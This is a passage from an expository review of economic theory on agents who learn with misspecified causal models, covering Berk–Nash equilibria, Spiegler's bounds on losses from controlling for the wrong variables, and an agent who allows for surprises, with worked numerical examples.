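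Nyarko (1991) had already studied a special case of this problem in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*. According to Esponda and Pouzo, that work showed that no steady state exists unless the seller randomises. But false models do not always cause cycles. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence for a class of problems in which the agent can vary her action continuously and a single number summarises her beliefs.

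An agent with a false model can also hold on to a false causal belief. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises or criticises students after one performance and then sees another. The two performances are independent, so a student who did badly will usually do better next time whatever the instructor does, but she doesn't allow for this. If she criticises everyone below average and praises everyone above it, the criticised students improve by about 0.8 standard deviations and the praised ones get worse by the same amount. She concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, so she criticises even some students who did well, although she dislikes being unfair. Unlike the tribe, she keeps taking both actions and seeing their results, but she still doesn't correct her belief.

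When the agent plans ahead, Esponda and Pouzo's result also requires that all the best-fitting models make the same predictions about the actions she takes, so that she has no reason to continue experimenting. This condition fails for the patient with the useless test. Her two models fit equally badly but predict that a conclusive test would identify different drugs, so she never stops testing.

The result also requires that any model that gives a possible result zero probability has close neighbours that do not. Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which this fails:

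| | Chance of success with A | Chance of success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Model 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The truth | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The agent considers only these two models, and prefers A under Model 1 and B under Model 2. A single success with A permanently rules out Model 1. She then always chooses B, which succeeds three times as often as Model 2 predicts and exactly as often as Model 1 predicted. No Berk–Nash equilibrium exists in this case, but she is in a steady state in Halpern and colleagues' sense. Their framework will include many such cases, because causal models with few exogenous variables often give some results zero probability.

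### Learning from what other people did

Halpern and colleagues' agent learns from her own interventions. Many people instead learn from records of what others chose, where a common cause may explain both the choice and the outcome. To avoid mistaking this correlation for an effect of the choice, people often control for other variables, comparing only cases where those variables have the same values. In *Behavioral Causal Inference*, Spiegler (2025) asks how much people can lose by controlling for the wrong variables when their own choices become part of the data.

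In an earlier version of the paper, Spiegler (2023) assumes that a person's choice between two actions has no effect on an outcome that ranges from 0 to 1. Each person prefers one action for its own sake and loses θ, which is less than 1, by choosing the other. She will choose the other only if she wrongly believes that it improves the outcome by at least θ. If the data could show any pattern, people might lose nearly 1 on average.

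But people's responses to a spurious correlation can weaken it. Suppose 30% of students like mathematics and will earn 1 whatever they study, while everyone else will earn 0. Students who dislike mathematics lose 0.4 by studying it. If only those who liked it chose it, all mathematics graduates would earn 1 and all others 0, so studying it would seem to raise earnings by 1. Other students would therefore join them, lowering the graduates' average earnings until the apparent effect was only 0.4. At that point, 45% of all students would dislike mathematics and gain nothing from studying it, and the average loss across all students would be 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18.

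Spiegler proves upper limits on the average loss. They depend on whether people's sets of control variables are nested, which means that for any two people with different sets, one controls for everything the other does and more:

| Preferences | Nested sets | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the same option | 0 | 1 |
| A fraction γ prefers one option and the rest prefer the other | γ(1 − γ) | The larger of γ and 1 − γ |

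The second row assumes that the outcome depends only on people's preferences, as in the student example, where the limit is 0.21. Without this assumption, the limit for sets that are not nested is again 1.

To see why the first entry is zero, suppose nobody enjoys studying, and some people control for family background while others control for nothing. Those who control for it see that studying does not raise earnings, so they do not study, whatever their background. The others ignore background, so their choice cannot vary with it. Studying is therefore unrelated to background, and no false correlation between studying and earnings remains.

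Two groups can mislead each other when neither group's set of variables contains the other's. Suppose investment has no effect on profit, and a firm makes a profit of 1 only if its finances and technology are both good. Each is good half the time, independently. Half of firms employ a financial analyst and invest when finances are good. The other half employ a technology analyst and invest when technology is good.

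A financial analyst looks at past firms with good finances. Two thirds of those that invested made a profit. The firms that did not invest were those whose technology analysts had seen bad technology, and none of them made a profit. Investing therefore seems to raise the chance of a profit by 2/3, and a technology analyst draws the same conclusion from firms with good technology. Both kinds of analyst will keep paying up to 2/3 for an investment that has no effect on profit.

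These limits on what could happen do not estimate how much people actually lose. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* notes that economic applications of mistaken causal models have remained largely theoretical because there is still little evidence about real behaviour.

### An agent who expects surprises

Certainty keeps the tribe praying, so the obvious remedy is to give every model some probability. But an agent cannot do this for models that have never occurred to her. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe an agent who knows that she may be missing something but not what it is, an idea that Edi Karni and Vierø had developed for other models of choice. They add three elements:

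- v\* is the value she places on making an observation that overturns her current beliefs.
- ξ(a) is her probability that action a will produce such a surprise.
- τ is a rule for revising ξ after each observation.

The value of an action becomes

VAL\*(a, μ, ξ) = ξ(a)v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) Σ_M Σ_u [UTIL(M^a, u) + δ max_a′ VAL\*(a′, μ^a_M,u, τ(ξ, o))] π(u) μ(M)

where o is the result of a in context u. In a steady state for such an agent, the action must maximise VAL\*, and its results must leave both μ and ξ unchanged.

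The printed formula appears to contain a mistake. It defines o as the result in the *true* model M\*, but the sum describes what the agent expects, and she does not know M\*. Two agents with the same beliefs could then value an action differently just because different models were true. The formula also uses this result in the part that assumes no surprise, even though the true result may be the surprise. Replacing M\* with M, the model in the sum, fixes both problems. The definition of a steady state should still use the true model, because it concerns what actually happens.

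Suppose the tribe has δ = 0.99, never expects a surprise from praying, and would stop expecting one from skipping after a single unsurprising morning. Praying forever is worth 900. Skipping one prayer without a surprise is worth 0 + 0.99 × 900 = 891. If the surprise is that the sun rises anyway, skipping is worth 10 that day and 10 every day after, for a discounted total of 1,000. With v\* = 1,000, the tribe should skip a prayer if ξ is above 9/109, or about 8%. A tribe that gives the true model a small probability has the same threshold. The new terms can therefore have the same effect as ordinary doubt, provided the tribe has a good estimate of v\*.

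Halpern and colleagues call v\* the agent's best guess but do not explain how she would arrive at it. She might estimate it from her past surprises, but these are a biased sample, because an agent who usually takes the action that looks best tends to be surprised by actions she has overrated. At δ = 0.9, the governor expected the bounty to be worth −10, but he got −5 followed by −2 in every later period, for a discounted total of −23. If he learned from this that surprises are bad, he would avoid experiments, including those that could show him he had underrated an action.

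With only one possible context, she can do better by calculating limits on v\*, the value of a surprise. The tribe knows that its usual prayer will still be followed by a sunrise, whatever it learns by skipping one. A surprise is therefore worth at least 891, the value of a day without a sunrise followed by a return to praying. It is worth at most 1,000 if nothing is better than a free sunrise every day. The tribe's decision depends on where v\* lies between these limits. If v\* is 900 or below, the tribe should never skip a prayer. If v\* is 920, it should skip one only if ξ is above 31%. The limits also differ between actions, whereas Halpern and colleagues use the same v\* for all of them.

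Allowing for surprises does not help the agent who switches between r and l, because no result is ever inexplicable to her. If anything, a sensible τ would lower ξ with every ordinary success or failure. After 1,000 periods she would have about 500 successes, although she had expected at least 625. To notice the shortfall, she would have to check how often her predictions come true. She would then have to reconsider both models once her record fell below some threshold, like the one Bramley and colleagues suggest for human learners.
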